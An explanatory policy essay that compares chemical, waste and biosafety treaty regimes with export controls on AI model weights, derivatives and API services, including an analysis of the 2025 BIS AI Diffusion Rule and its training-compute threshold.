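# What export and notification regimes for AI models should cover: weights, derivatives and services

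## Export licences, notification and consent, and the forms an AI model takes

States use export control law to decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave their territory. Governments created it to control weapons and the machine tools, chemicals and electronics used to make them. In January 2025 the United States extended it to artificial intelligence (AI) models. This raised a difficulty that machine tools do not, because a model can reach someone abroad as a file, as an altered version of that file, as a second model trained on the first one's answers, or as a service running on a remote computer. A law that requires permission to export a model could refer to any of these.

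The purpose of the law should determine what counts as exporting an AI model. States already control trade in many dangerous things, for different reasons and for the benefit of different states.

### Who decides, and for whose sake

An export licence is the exporting state's permission for a transfer that would otherwise be unlawful. The exporting state mostly decides for its own protection. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* is the statutory basis for controls on goods with both civil and military uses. Its first listed aim is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US national security. Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, attacks on critical infrastructure and the preservation of American military superiority come further down the list. Human rights do too, so the motive is not always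 the exporter's own safety. The receiving state has no say, even if it wants the goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs this system through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter has to determine whether the regulations cover an item, and then whether any provision requires a licence to send it to a particular place and user. An item can fall under the regulations without needing a licence, as BIS explains in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and many goods are exported this way.

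Export notification is much weaker, requiring only that the importing state be told about a transfer. The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and pesticides, in force since 2004, is a good example. The treaty text, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2005), sets out the duty of a state that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home while its firms still export it. That state must notify the importing state before the first export after the ban or restriction, and then before the first export in each calendar year. The importing state must acknowledge receipt. If it does not do so within thirty days, the exporting state must send a second notice and make reasonable efforts to see that it arrives. The article on export notification does not require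 the exporter to delay the shipment. As FAO describes it, the procedure requires no decision from the importing state but alerts it to a chemical that may be in use on its territory, so that it can ask for more information and consider its own measures.

Under prior informed consent, a transfer may go ahead only after the importing state has been informed and has agreed. The Rotterdam Convention also has this procedure, for chemicals on a list that its member states draw up. A chemical is listed after at least two states from different regions have reported banning or severely restricting it, a committee of experts has recommended listing it, and the full conference of members has agreed by consensus. Each member then has nine months to say whether it will accept future imports, refuse them, or accept them on conditions, and exporting states must make their firms comply with the answer. The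 yearly notifications to an importing state stop once it has answered and the secretariat has passed the answer on.

The Rotterdam procedure thus requires consent once per chemical, whereas the Basel Convention on hazardous waste requires it for each shipment. Under the version of the Basel Convention in force in January 2025 (published by the UN's environmental treaty portal, InforMEA, as *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, 2025), the exporting state may not let a shipment start until the importing state has consented in writing and confirmed that a contract exists for managing the waste in an environmentally sound way. States along the route also have a say.

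The treaties also differ on what happens when an importing state does not reply, which matters a good deal if many of the states concerned have small, overworked ministries. Under Basel, the shipment cannot go ahead without a reply. Rotterdam gives a weaker, temporary protection: exporters must hold back for a year unless the chemical is already registered in the importing state, is already used there without a ban, or the exporter obtains explicit consent. The Cartagena Protocol applies the same basic idea to living modified organisms but calls it advance informed agreement. The United States insisted on that term, Gupta notes in *Advance Informed Agreement* (2001), because "prior informed consent" called hazardous substances to mind.

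An exporting state sometimes restricts exports to protect people in the importing state rather than its own. Since December 2019, an amendment to the Basel Convention has required one group of states, mostly members of the OECD, to prohibit exports of hazardous waste to states outside the group, even if the importing government would consent. It is therefore worth asking whom a proposed licence for AI models would protect, since the word "licence" does not settle this.

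None of the three instruments guarantees a state access to a model, since consent lets a state refuse a model but does not entitle it to receive one. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026, a draft that has not been peer reviewed) that for every state without a leading AI developer of its own, access is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Mayer Brown calls this step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A government that fears losing a model therefore needs a supply guarantee.

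### Why the purpose fixes the scope

A control meant to keep a capability from an adversary has to cover every practical route to that capability. American controls on AI chips barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips. But the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that it appeared these companies could rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the seller ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. That was a sensible reading of a law about physical and digital goods, but it let Chinese firms use the chips as long as the chips stayed outside China,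 which defeated the law's purpose. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through remote computing.

The 2018 statute already tends towards covering every route. It requires the President to impose controls whatever the underlying transaction, including a purchase order, a voluntary decision, an arrangement between branches of one company or a joint venture. But it also states that controls by one country on items widely available elsewhere are generally less effective. Some routes lie beyond the exporting state's reach, and closing the others achieves little if one of these is easy to use.

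It seems right that no denial regime closes every route and that an incomplete one can still be worth having. If the remaining route is slow, expensive or easy to watch, the control has still delayed access or yielded information. But its scope should be set with the remaining routes in mind, because otherwise nobody knows whether they provide a little of the access or most of it.

A consent regime has a different purpose from a regime of denial, so it can allow different exemptions. The Rotterdam Convention exempts small quantities of a chemical imported for research or analysis, as long as they are unlikely to affect health or the environment. This is reasonable for a treaty meant to protect farm workers from poisoning and rivers from pollution, since a few grams in a laboratory harm almost nobody. The same exemption could be disastrous in a regime of denial, because an adversary may need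 only a few grams to learn how to make more. The Convention does not cover chemical weapons.

Another clause makes the purpose clearer by requiring a state that refuses a listed chemical, or accepts it only on conditions, to apply the same rule to imports from every other source and to its own production for domestic use. This makes sense if the concern is the hazard's presence in the country, wherever it comes from. If a similar clause covered AI, a government that refused a foreign model would also have to refuse an equivalent one trained at home, which governments funding national AI programmes may not want to do.

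Consent and export-licensing regimes overlap, but each covers things the other has no reason to cover, so a consent regime is not always the narrower of the two. A crop pesticide may have no military value and still be something an importing state wants to be told about. The Basel Convention goes further and lets national law add to the wastes that count as hazardous, so a shipment that is harmless under the exporting state's law can still need the importing state's consent. By analogy, a medical chatbot that gives bad advice in a language its developer never tested would interest the receiving state's health ministry but not an export-control officer.

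Even a rule that requires only notification has to define which exports it covers. Some chemicals have both pesticide and industrial uses, and a state may have banned only one of them. FAO reports that exporting states interpret their duty to notify in two ways. Some notify whatever the chemical's intended use abroad, while others notify only when that use is the banned one. The second interpretation would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because the exporter often cannot say what the buyer will use it for.

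### One model, from training to use

Suppose a company in one country trains a language model, and people in other countries want its capabilities. The company starts with code that specifies a network's layers, how they connect and how text passes through them. The network contains a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After doing this over an enormous body of text, the company stops and saves the weights.

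That saved file is the most obvious thing that can cross a border. Whoever has the weights, the code and enough suitable chips can run the model without the company's help or knowledge. A model is closed-weight if the company keeps the file to itself and open-weight if it lets anyone download it. The file is large but easy to transport. Woodward and Rogoyski say that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here can be taken to mean weights. At one byte per weight, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive, though running the model takes far more equipment.

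The code can be transferred separately. It is small compared with the weights, and much of it follows published designs, so a competent team can often write its own. Without the weights, it produces an untrained network. Still, American law has long covered code. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025), releasing source code to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States.

Another form is the fine-tuned copy. To fine-tune a model, an engineer continues training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal documents or records of successful cyberattacks. The weights usually change only slightly, and the result is a new file with new behaviour, made for a small fraction of the original's cost. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and instead train a small add-on file, which is useless by itself but changes the model's behaviour when the two are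 loaded together. An exporter may then send only the add-on across the border, because the original model, which provides most of the capability, is already there.

A student model is less closely connected to the original. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than the answer alone. The student has its own weights, often far fewer, and need not contain any copied from the teacher. It will usually be weaker than the teacher overall, but it may come close on the tasks the prompts covered.

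Finally, the company can keep the weights file on its own servers and sell use of the model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a prompt over the network to those servers, where the model runs, and receives the answer. The company can record what each account asks for, decline to answer, or close the account at any time. It can do none of these things to someone who has a copy of the file.

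When a customer abroad uses a model through an API, the customer receives answers, which are text or code to keep, and also has access, which is the continuing ability to ask the model about anything. A single answer might matter enormously if it explains how to make a nerve agent, but the value usually lies in being able to ask thousands of questions. An API also does not guarantee that the weights stay in the country. A company that wants faster service for customers in Asia may copy the weights to a data centre in Singapore, and they then cross a border even though no customer receives them.

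### What the law should name

The simplest course is to name an object, either a specific file or files of a given description, so that people can tell what they may not send. Under the 2018 statute, effective controls depend on a clear understanding, inside and outside government, of which items are controlled. The Rotterdam list shows how precisely an object can be defined. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *Text of the Convention* (2025), its latest additions include the insecticide fenthion, but only in ultra-low-volume formulations with at least 640 grams of active ingredient per litre. A control that names an object may miss fine-tuned models, which are different files from the original and can be cheap to make.

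So a legislature might also cover derived models, for which there are partial precedents. The Rotterdam Convention treats a substance as the same chemical whether it is alone or in a mixture. The American regulations cover foreign-made software if controlled American software makes up more than a certain share of its value, 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few. Both rules depend on being able to identify the original in the product. This is more or less possible with a fine-tuned model, though it is far from obvious how to calculate the original's percentage share. It may not be possible at all with a student model.

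The law could also control what a person abroad becomes able to do, rather than particular files. This approach best fits the purpose of denial but is the hardest to administer, because the same ability might come from a model trained locally, a textbook or a colleague. For example, a firm abroad might buy API access, collect a million answers and train a student model on them. A rule about weights would not cover this, and a rule about models descended from them would cover it only if learning from answers counts as descent. A rule about abilities would cover it, along with a great deal that nobody intended to control.

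## What the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers and exempts

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. It supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN conservation treaty, and has 173 parties. Its negotiators had to decide whether to require an importing state's consent only for modified organisms or also for goods made from them. They chose organisms only, and then exempted most trade in those organisms from the consent procedure.

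Scope was one of the main disputes in the negotiations over the Cartagena Protocol. A coalition of exporters known as the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) wanted to keep bulk grain out of the consent procedure. Most developing countries, negotiating as the Like-Minded Group, wanted the procedure to cover all modified organisms and the products made from them. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, a working group met six times between 1996 and 1999, and a conference in Cartagena, Colombia, then failed to agree on a compromise in February 1999. Delegates adopted the text when the conference resumed in Montreal in January 2000, and the Protocol entered into force in September 2003. The foreword to *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, by Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues,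 calls it the first binding international agreement on biosafety.

### The definition

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) defines a living organism in Article 3 as "any biological entity capable of transferring or replicating genetic material". The definition includes sterile organisms, viruses and viroids (small loops of RNA that infect plants). Many biologists would not call a virus alive, but the negotiators included viruses because they cared about whether genetic material could spread, and viruses spread it effectively.

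The Protocol defines a living modified organism as a living organism with "a novel combination of genetic material obtained through the use of modern biotechnology". The definition therefore depends on both the organism's genetic makeup and the process that produced it. Modern biotechnology covers two kinds of technique. The first is in vitro nucleic acid techniques, which means work on DNA or RNA outside a living organism, such as splicing a bacterial gene into a plant's DNA. The second is fusing cells from organisms of different taxonomic families. In either case, the technique must "overcome natural physiological reproductive or recombination barriers" and must not be one that traditional breeders use.

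An organism can pass one test and fail the other. Plant breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation and kept the useful mutants. These plants may be genetically new, but they fall outside the Protocol because irradiation is neither an in vitro nucleic acid technique nor cell fusion. A breeder might also insert a gene into a plant, cross that plant with an unmodified one, and keep only the seedlings that did not inherit the gene. These seedlings have a laboratory technique in their ancestry, but they also fall outside the Protocol because they lack the genetic combination it produced.

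The Protocol's definition of a living modified organism is harder to apply to gene editing. A laboratory can now delete a few letters of a plant's DNA and produce a plant that could have arisen by chance mutation. Governments disagree about whether such a plant contains a novel combination of genetic material and whether the technique overcame a natural barrier. The negotiators wrote the definition in the 1990s with inserted genes in mind, and it fits those cases best.

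The Protocol's definition of a living modified organism sets no minimum amount of modification. A maize plant with one inserted gene among tens of thousands qualifies as fully as a plant with fifty, whereas the American rule on foreign-made software depends on what share of the product's value comes from controlled American software. Offspring are living modified organisms if they carry the new combination of genetic material, wherever they grew, but not if they have lost it.

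The Protocol does not specify when a descendant becomes a different organism. This matters because the consent procedure applies to the first movement of an organism, and a state's decision may specify how it will apply to later imports of "the same" one. Suppose a state has approved one maize that resists insects and another that tolerates a herbicide, and a seed company crosses them by ordinary breeding. The state has already examined each trait, but not the two together. The Protocol does not specify whether the cross needs a new notification. European Union law requires separate authorisation for such crosses, while American regulators have generally relied on their approval of the parents.

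### How consent works

Advance informed agreement, the Protocol's form of consent, applies before the first intentional movement of a living modified organism between parties, if the organism is for intentional introduction into the importing country's environment. Seed for planting is the standard case, and live fish for stocking a lake would be another.

The exporting state must notify the importing state's competent authority in writing, or make the exporter do so. An annex lists the notification's required contents, including a description of the genetic modification, the technique used, the intended use, a risk assessment and the organism's legal status in the exporting country. The exporting state must also require by law that the exporter's information be accurate. This is useful because the importing state may have no independent way to check a foreign company's account of its own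 product.

The importing state then has ninety days to acknowledge receipt. In the acknowledgement, the state must give the date of receipt and indicate whether the notification appears complete. It must also indicate whether it will follow the Protocol's procedure or its own domestic rules, which must be consistent with the Protocol. Within the same ninety days, the state must tell the notifier whether the movement requires written consent. The state can instead choose in advance to let its silence count as permission, in which case the movement may proceed once at least ninety days have passed without a subsequent written consent.

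If the importing state requires written consent, it has 270 days from receipt of the notification to announce a decision. This period includes the 90 days for acknowledgement, so for a notification received on 1 March, the state must acknowledge receipt by 30 May and announce its decision by 26 November. The state may approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It may also extend the period by a defined time or ask for more information, in which case the days spent waiting do not count towards the 270. It must give reasons for anything other than unconditional consent.

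An importing state does not consent by failing to acknowledge a notification or by failing to announce a decision within 270 days. Its silence does not count as a refusal either, so the exporter has to wait for a decision that may come late or never. Requiring explicit consent protects a small ministry with two biosafety officers, but it also lets any ministry block an import without defending its reasons. An exporter could reasonably prefer a refusal, because a refusal comes with reasons.

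A decision must rest on a scientifically sound risk assessment, which the importing state can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. Under Article 10, however, a lack of scientific certainty about an organism's potential adverse effects does not prevent the state from taking a decision to avoid or minimise them. An exporter therefore cannot argue that a state must allow an organism just because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The importing countries regarded this provision as one of their main gains.

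The importing state may also change its decision, including by withdrawing consent, at any time in light of new scientific information on possible harm. It must then inform earlier notifiers within thirty days and explain why. An exporter can ask for a review if circumstances have changed or new evidence has appeared, and the state must answer within ninety days. The state may require a new risk assessment for later imports of an organism it has already allowed.

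### What escapes the consent procedure

Some exemptions remove an organism from the whole Protocol, while others remove it only from advance informed agreement. The exemption for medicines is of the first kind. Article 5 excludes the movement of living modified organisms that are pharmaceuticals for humans, such as a live vaccine made from an engineered virus, provided that other international agreements or organisations address them. Mackenzie and colleagues explain why pharmaceuticals were controversial. Many developing countries wanted them included, while states with large drug industries feared that a biosafety procedure would delay medicines. The compromise was to exempt only medicines addressed elsewhere, but the article does not say how much oversight "addressed" requires. Veterinary vaccines are not exempt, and a state may still assess the risks of any living modified organism, including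 an exempt medicine, before deciding on its import.

Two further exemptions depend on where the organism is going. Organisms in transit need no agreement from the countries they pass through, although those countries may regulate transport across their territory, whereas the Basel Convention on hazardous waste gives transit states a say. Organisms for contained use are exempt if the use meets the importing state's standards. Contained use means work inside a facility with specific measures that effectively limit the organisms' contact with the outside world and their impact on it. Laboratories constantly exchange modified mice and bacteria, and a 270-day wait for each new strain would have made much ordinary biology impractical. But if a laboratory imports a modified plant for its greenhouse and later decides to sow it outdoors, the procedure doesn't apply because the plant crosses no border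 at that point, and the importing state has to rely on its own law.

The largest exemption is for commodities, meaning organisms intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. Most modified grain falls into this category. The exporting countries argued that modern grain handling mixes the harvests of thousands of farms in silos and ships, and that requiring separate notification and consent for each modified variety would disrupt the trade. The importing countries replied that a maize kernel sold as feed will still grow if a farmer plants it. Both were right, and the resulting rules treat two identical kernels differently depending on how the importer intends to use them.

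For commodities, the Protocol instead requires states to publish their approvals. A state that approves a modified crop for domestic use must report this to the Biosafety Clearing-House within fifteen days if the crop may be traded internationally as a commodity. The clearing-house is a shared information system set up by the Protocol to hold the parties' biosafety laws, summaries of their risk assessments and their final import decisions. Other states can look up the approval and restrict the crop under their own regulations. A developing country that has no such regulations can declare that it will decide on first imports within 270 days, after a risk assessment. If it then fails to decide, this counts as neither consent nor refusal.

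Importing states therefore have to start the process for grain, whereas for seed the exporting side must approach the importing state and then wait. The exporting state posts a notice about the grain for everyone, and each importing state has to see it, judge whether it matters and pass a rule in time. A country with a well-staffed agency may get nearly as much protection this way, but one without may not learn of a new variety until people there have been eating it for a year.

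The Protocol also regulates some organisms outside its consent procedure by requiring documents to accompany shipments. Grain shipments must carry papers stating that they "may contain" living modified organisms and are not intended for release into the environment. Organisms shipped for contained use need papers that identify them as modified and state any requirements for safe handling.

Parties to the Protocol can make further exemptions. Article 13 lets an importing state announce that certain imports may enter at the same time as it is notified of them, or need no agreement, if adequate safety measures are in place. Article 14 lets groups of states make their own arrangements for movements between them, as long as these do not lower the level of protection. The parties can also jointly exempt an organism that they identify as unlikely to do harm. These clauses make the breadth of the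 definition more tolerable, because harmless organisms that it covers can later be exempted from the procedure.

The Protocol defines export as an intentional movement. No one can seek consent before an accident, such as a storm carrying modified insects over a border, so Article 17 requires notification afterwards. As soon as a state knows of a release under its jurisdiction that may cross a border and is likely to have significant adverse effects, it must notify the states that may be affected, including those that never joined the Protocol. The notice should describe the organism, the estimated quantity, the circumstances and date of the release, and any known ways of managing the risk. The notifying state must then consult the others immediately so that they can respond.

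Parties may trade with non-parties. Article 24 requires this trade to be consistent with the Protocol's objective and allows parties to make agreements with non-parties about it. Parties must also encourage non-parties to join the Protocol and to contribute information to the clearing-house. The Basel Convention, by contrast, prohibits trade in hazardous waste with non-parties unless a separate agreement covers it. A similar ban in the Cartagena Protocol would have pressed the grain exporters to join, but importers could hardly have made the threat credible, because many of them would have had to give up a large part of their food supply if the exporters had stayed out.

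### Products of modified organisms

During the negotiations, the phrase "products thereof" stood for everything made from a modified organism. The phrase has a much narrower role in the final text. In Article 20 it means "processed materials that are of living modified organism origin" containing detectable new combinations of replicable genetic material. States must include information about such products, where appropriate, in the risk-assessment summaries they give to the clearing-house. The annexes also mention them in their lists of what a notification should contain and what a risk assessor should consider. No article requires an importing state's consent before a processed product may enter.

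A modified soybean can germinate, so it is a living modified organism. Soybean meal cannot germinate, but it fits the description of a product if it contains detectable pieces of the inserted DNA. Highly refined oil from the same beans usually contains too little DNA to detect, so it probably fits neither category.

The exclusion fits the Protocol's purpose of protecting biological diversity, with human health taken into account. A living seed, unlike a sack of meal, can pass an inserted gene to wild relatives or to a neighbour's field. Someone worried mainly about eating modified food, or about being able to avoid it, will find the distinction much less persuasive, because food made from either may be equally objectionable to them. The Protocol leaves that person's government to act under its own food law. Article 2 allows measures stricter than the Protocol's own only if they are consistent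 with the state's other international obligations, which in practice include trade agreements.

An AI model's answers are like soybean meal in that a customer who receives one gets nothing that can run or reproduce the model. But although nobody can grow soybeans from any quantity of meal, a developer can train a student model on enough answers.

### Exporters outside the treaty, and the Yerevan meeting

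The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia are not parties to the Protocol, though all four helped to shape its exemptions as members of the Miami Group. Canada and Argentina signed the Protocol but did not ratify it. Only parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity may join, which excludes the United States. Brazil, another very large exporter of modified crops, is a party to the Protocol.

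The absence of these exporters matters less because an importing country can write the same notification requirement into its domestic law. Article 8 does not bind the United States, so an American seed company has no duty under the Protocol to notify anyone, but the importing country can refuse seed that arrives without a notification. The company will usually comply if it wants the market. The importing country does lose the exporting government's help in making sure the company's information is accurate, and with commodities it cannot count on that government to report new approvals to the clearing-house.

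It is uncertain how often importing states have used the full advance informed agreement procedure, and even a complete count would be hard to interpret. One approval may cover every later shipment of the same organism. A state can also process a notification under its own law or exempt a class of imports in advance. Most of the tonnage consists of commodities, which the Protocol's text leaves outside the procedure. We should therefore expect few decisions even if every exporter obeyed the rules, so a low number would not by itself show that the Protocol had failed.

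The parties held their twelfth meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, together with the conference of the wider Convention. At preparatory talks in October 2025, they disagreed over how to assess the risks of modified organisms, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Third World Network, a campaigning and research organisation, listed risk assessment among the topics on which those talks left many issues unresolved. A further round in Nairobi produced a recommendation on the review of the Protocol's implementation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

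Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the Yerevan conference reached decisions on about fifty agenda items, including the risk assessment of living modified organisms and synthetic biology, and mentions no change to the Protocol's definitions or exemptions. Guidance on risk assessment can affect how an importing state examines an organism after receiving a notification, but it does not extend the notification requirement to more organisms. The parties would have to amend the treaty to do that, and an amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

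### How far organisms resemble model weights

Organisms are a better comparison for model weights than most controlled goods are, because organisms reproduce. A farmer can save part of a harvest and sow it, so one shipment of seed may become a permanent population. Weights do not multiply by themselves, but anyone who has the file can easily copy it. In both cases the first transfer matters most, and the power to withdraw consent later is weaker than it appears. A state that changes its mind about a modified crop can stop new imports, but it may never recover the seed that farmers have already exchanged. The Protocol lets a state ask the country of origin to take back or destroy an illegal shipment at the origin country's expense. That remedy is reasonable for a shipload of grain but would work poorly for a file that people have already copied.

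Recipients can also change what they have imported. A breeder can cross an imported variety with a local one and produce a plant that the original notification never described, just as an engineer can fine-tune a model for a purpose its developer never tested. The Protocol covers offspring that inherit the inserted combination of genetic material. This works because the combination is a particular stretch of DNA, which a descendant either has or lacks. Fine-tuning, by contrast, may slightly change any of a model's weights, and no single stretch of the file holds the capability that worried the regulator.

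The comparison is weaker for enforcement. Seed arrives in sacks or containers through ports where customs officers can hold it, with papers naming an exporter and an importer. A company can send weights over an ordinary network connection, with no customs check where the data enters the country. An importing state could still punish an importer for failing to declare a model, but only if it discovered the import.

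Inspectors can also test organisms. A laboratory that knows which DNA sequence a developer inserted can find it in a sample of grain even when only a small fraction of the kernels contain it. The parties rely on this ability enough that they adopted a separate decision on detection and identification at their tenth meeting, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's report of that meeting. An inspector with access to a weights file can easily tell whether it is an exact copy of a known one by comparing short digital fingerprints of the two files. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and an inspector who can only send prompts to a model on someone else's server has no file to fingerprint. A rule on weights modelled on the Protocol would therefore depend much more on what developers and importers declare.

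## Closed model weights

The weights file is the easiest form of an AI model for a law to define. Its contents are definite, it sits on particular storage devices, and a careful company can say where each copy is and who can open it. Export law depends on whether a particular thing moved from one place to another, which can be established for a file but not for an ability.

A model's weights hold most of what an adversary would want. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the agency chose to control the weights and not the rest of the model because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. A foreign laboratory that obtained everything except the weights would still face nearly all of the expense. BIS added that developers usually build in safeguards against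 dangerous requests, such as requests for help with chemical weapons, and that someone who holds the weights can remove them more easily.

Unlike chips, which the same regulation covered, weights can be copied. BIS gave most countries a quota of chips, measured by processing power, and agreed to stop counting chips that broke or got lost. A quota for weights would be pointless, because anyone with one copy can make as many more as they want, and revoking the licence recalls none of them. BIS reasoned that even one diversion carried extreme risks, and gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains a model's weights and so has the model's capabilities permanently. A licensing officer therefore has to judge the recipient correctly the first time.

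### What classification 4E091 covered

BIS published this regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the rule's controls on model weights as the first ever. The rule added them as a new entry, 4E091, on the Commerce Control List, which exporters check to see whether an item may need a licence.

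BIS controlled the "parameters" of certain models and defined a parameter as "any value learned during training (e.g., network weights, biases, etc.)". Strictly, a weight is a number the network multiplies by and a bias is one it adds, but most writers call both weights. The definition covers every number learned in training but not the surrounding code.

BIS limited the entry to models trained with 10^26 or more "operations" (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications), because an entry that covered all learned values would have included spam filters. The count includes initial training and later training, such as fine-tuning, but excludes the collection and curation of training data. BIS also exempted published weights, and made a separate allowance for developers who train published weights further.

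BIS chose the 10^26 threshold based on which models it thought it could still control, as well as which it thought were dangerous. It wrote that models below the threshold had already "shown concerning capabilities", but it expected controls on them to be ineffective because companies already stored such models all over the world and foreign developers also offered them. BIS therefore aimed the controls at the next generation of models, which government experts believed would make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

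A developer can estimate its own count of training operations with a standard formula, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Tokens are the fragments into which a program divides text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The program uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the network.

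Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is just below the threshold, so the model's owner can export it without a 4E091 licence. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26 and makes the model a controlled item. The extra 5 per cent of computation may have barely changed its abilities.

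Any numerical threshold produces cases like this, but this one is unusually easy for a developer to stay below. Companies save copies of a model at intervals during training, in case a machine fails. The copy saved after 41 trillion tokens has used 9.84 × 10^25 operations and would be free for export, even if the finished model was not. The count also depends on the model's design. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should then count only those. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time, trained on the same 40 trillion tokens, comes to 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It would need no licence, although its file would be five times as large as the controlled model's.

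The count also becomes less certain as training methods become more varied. Developers now improve models by having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating these attempts takes a great deal of computation, which seems natural to count as training. Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones. It is much less clear whether that computation counts as training or as the excluded "collection and curation" of data.

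A second test could raise the threshold over time. Under a note to the entry, 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. This made sense because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free to download, but BIS wrote the test in terms of operations. Suppose a published model reaches a certain score using 5 × 10^25 operations, while a less efficient company uses 2 × 10^26 and gets a lower score. Read literally, the note leaves the worse model under control, because its developer used more operations than the better one needed. Under BIS's summary, which describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, the worse model would have been exempt.

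### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every destination, including Canada. The rule's preamble describes how BIS would treat applications in more than one way, and in one passage applies a presumption of denial to all of them. The regulation applies that presumption when the end user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters outside a list of nineteen places: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list omits most members of the European Union, including Poland, Austria and Portugal.

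A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let firms based in the listed places receive controlled weights without applying for a licence. It covered deliveries anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The weights had to stay in a facility that met security guidelines annexed to the rule, and BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet them. A Brazilian company's office in Paris could not use the exception, because BIS considered where the parent company was headquartered as well as where the weights were delivered.

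BIS also claimed authority over models that no American had made. If a company trained a model on chips that fell under American export rules and belonged to certain listed classes, weights above the threshold fell under American rules too, wherever the training happened. Unlike the American rule on foreign-made software, this one set no minimum share of American content. BIS justified it by finding that many foreign developers of advanced models used chips produced directly with American technology.

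Suppose a French company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in a Norwegian data centre. It could have sent the weights to its own servers in São Paulo under the exception, provided the facility was secure enough. It would have needed a licence from BIS to give them to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would presumably have refused. A weights file does not show which chips the model was trained on, so BIS would have had to learn this from purchase records, cloud providers or the developer's own announcements.

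The same provision covered a case that probably worried BIS more, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, trains a model there and transfers the weights to Beijing. BIS also added a red flag to its compliance guidance for cloud providers that helped to train a model above the threshold for a customer with a parent outside the nineteen places. The provider had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to. If it let the export go ahead without a licence, it risked liability for aiding the violation.

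Releasing weights to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. Without an exemption, an AI company in San Francisco would have needed a licence for many of its engineers. BIS therefore exempted permanent regular employees of firms headquartered in the listed places, whatever their nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could work directly with the weights, while a visiting academic of the same nationality probably could not. The exemption let the industry, which employs many foreign researchers, keep working, but it also meant that the rule did little about the risk from insiders.

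### Training compute as a measure of danger

BIS described training compute, the number of operations used in training, as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. For a given architecture, more compute generally produces a better model. Compute is also convenient to administer because a developer sets its compute budget before training, so it knows in advance whether the model will need a licence. Tests of dangerous ability can be run only once a model exists, and a developer can deliberately lower its score. BIS said better measures might become available and that it would consider them.

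The evidence on cheaper training was awkward for BIS almost at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model called V3 in December 2024 and reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. On 20 January 2025, five days after BIS published its rule, DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 further to reason through problems. It reported results close to those of o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming. (DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so 4E091 would have exempted them whatever their size.)

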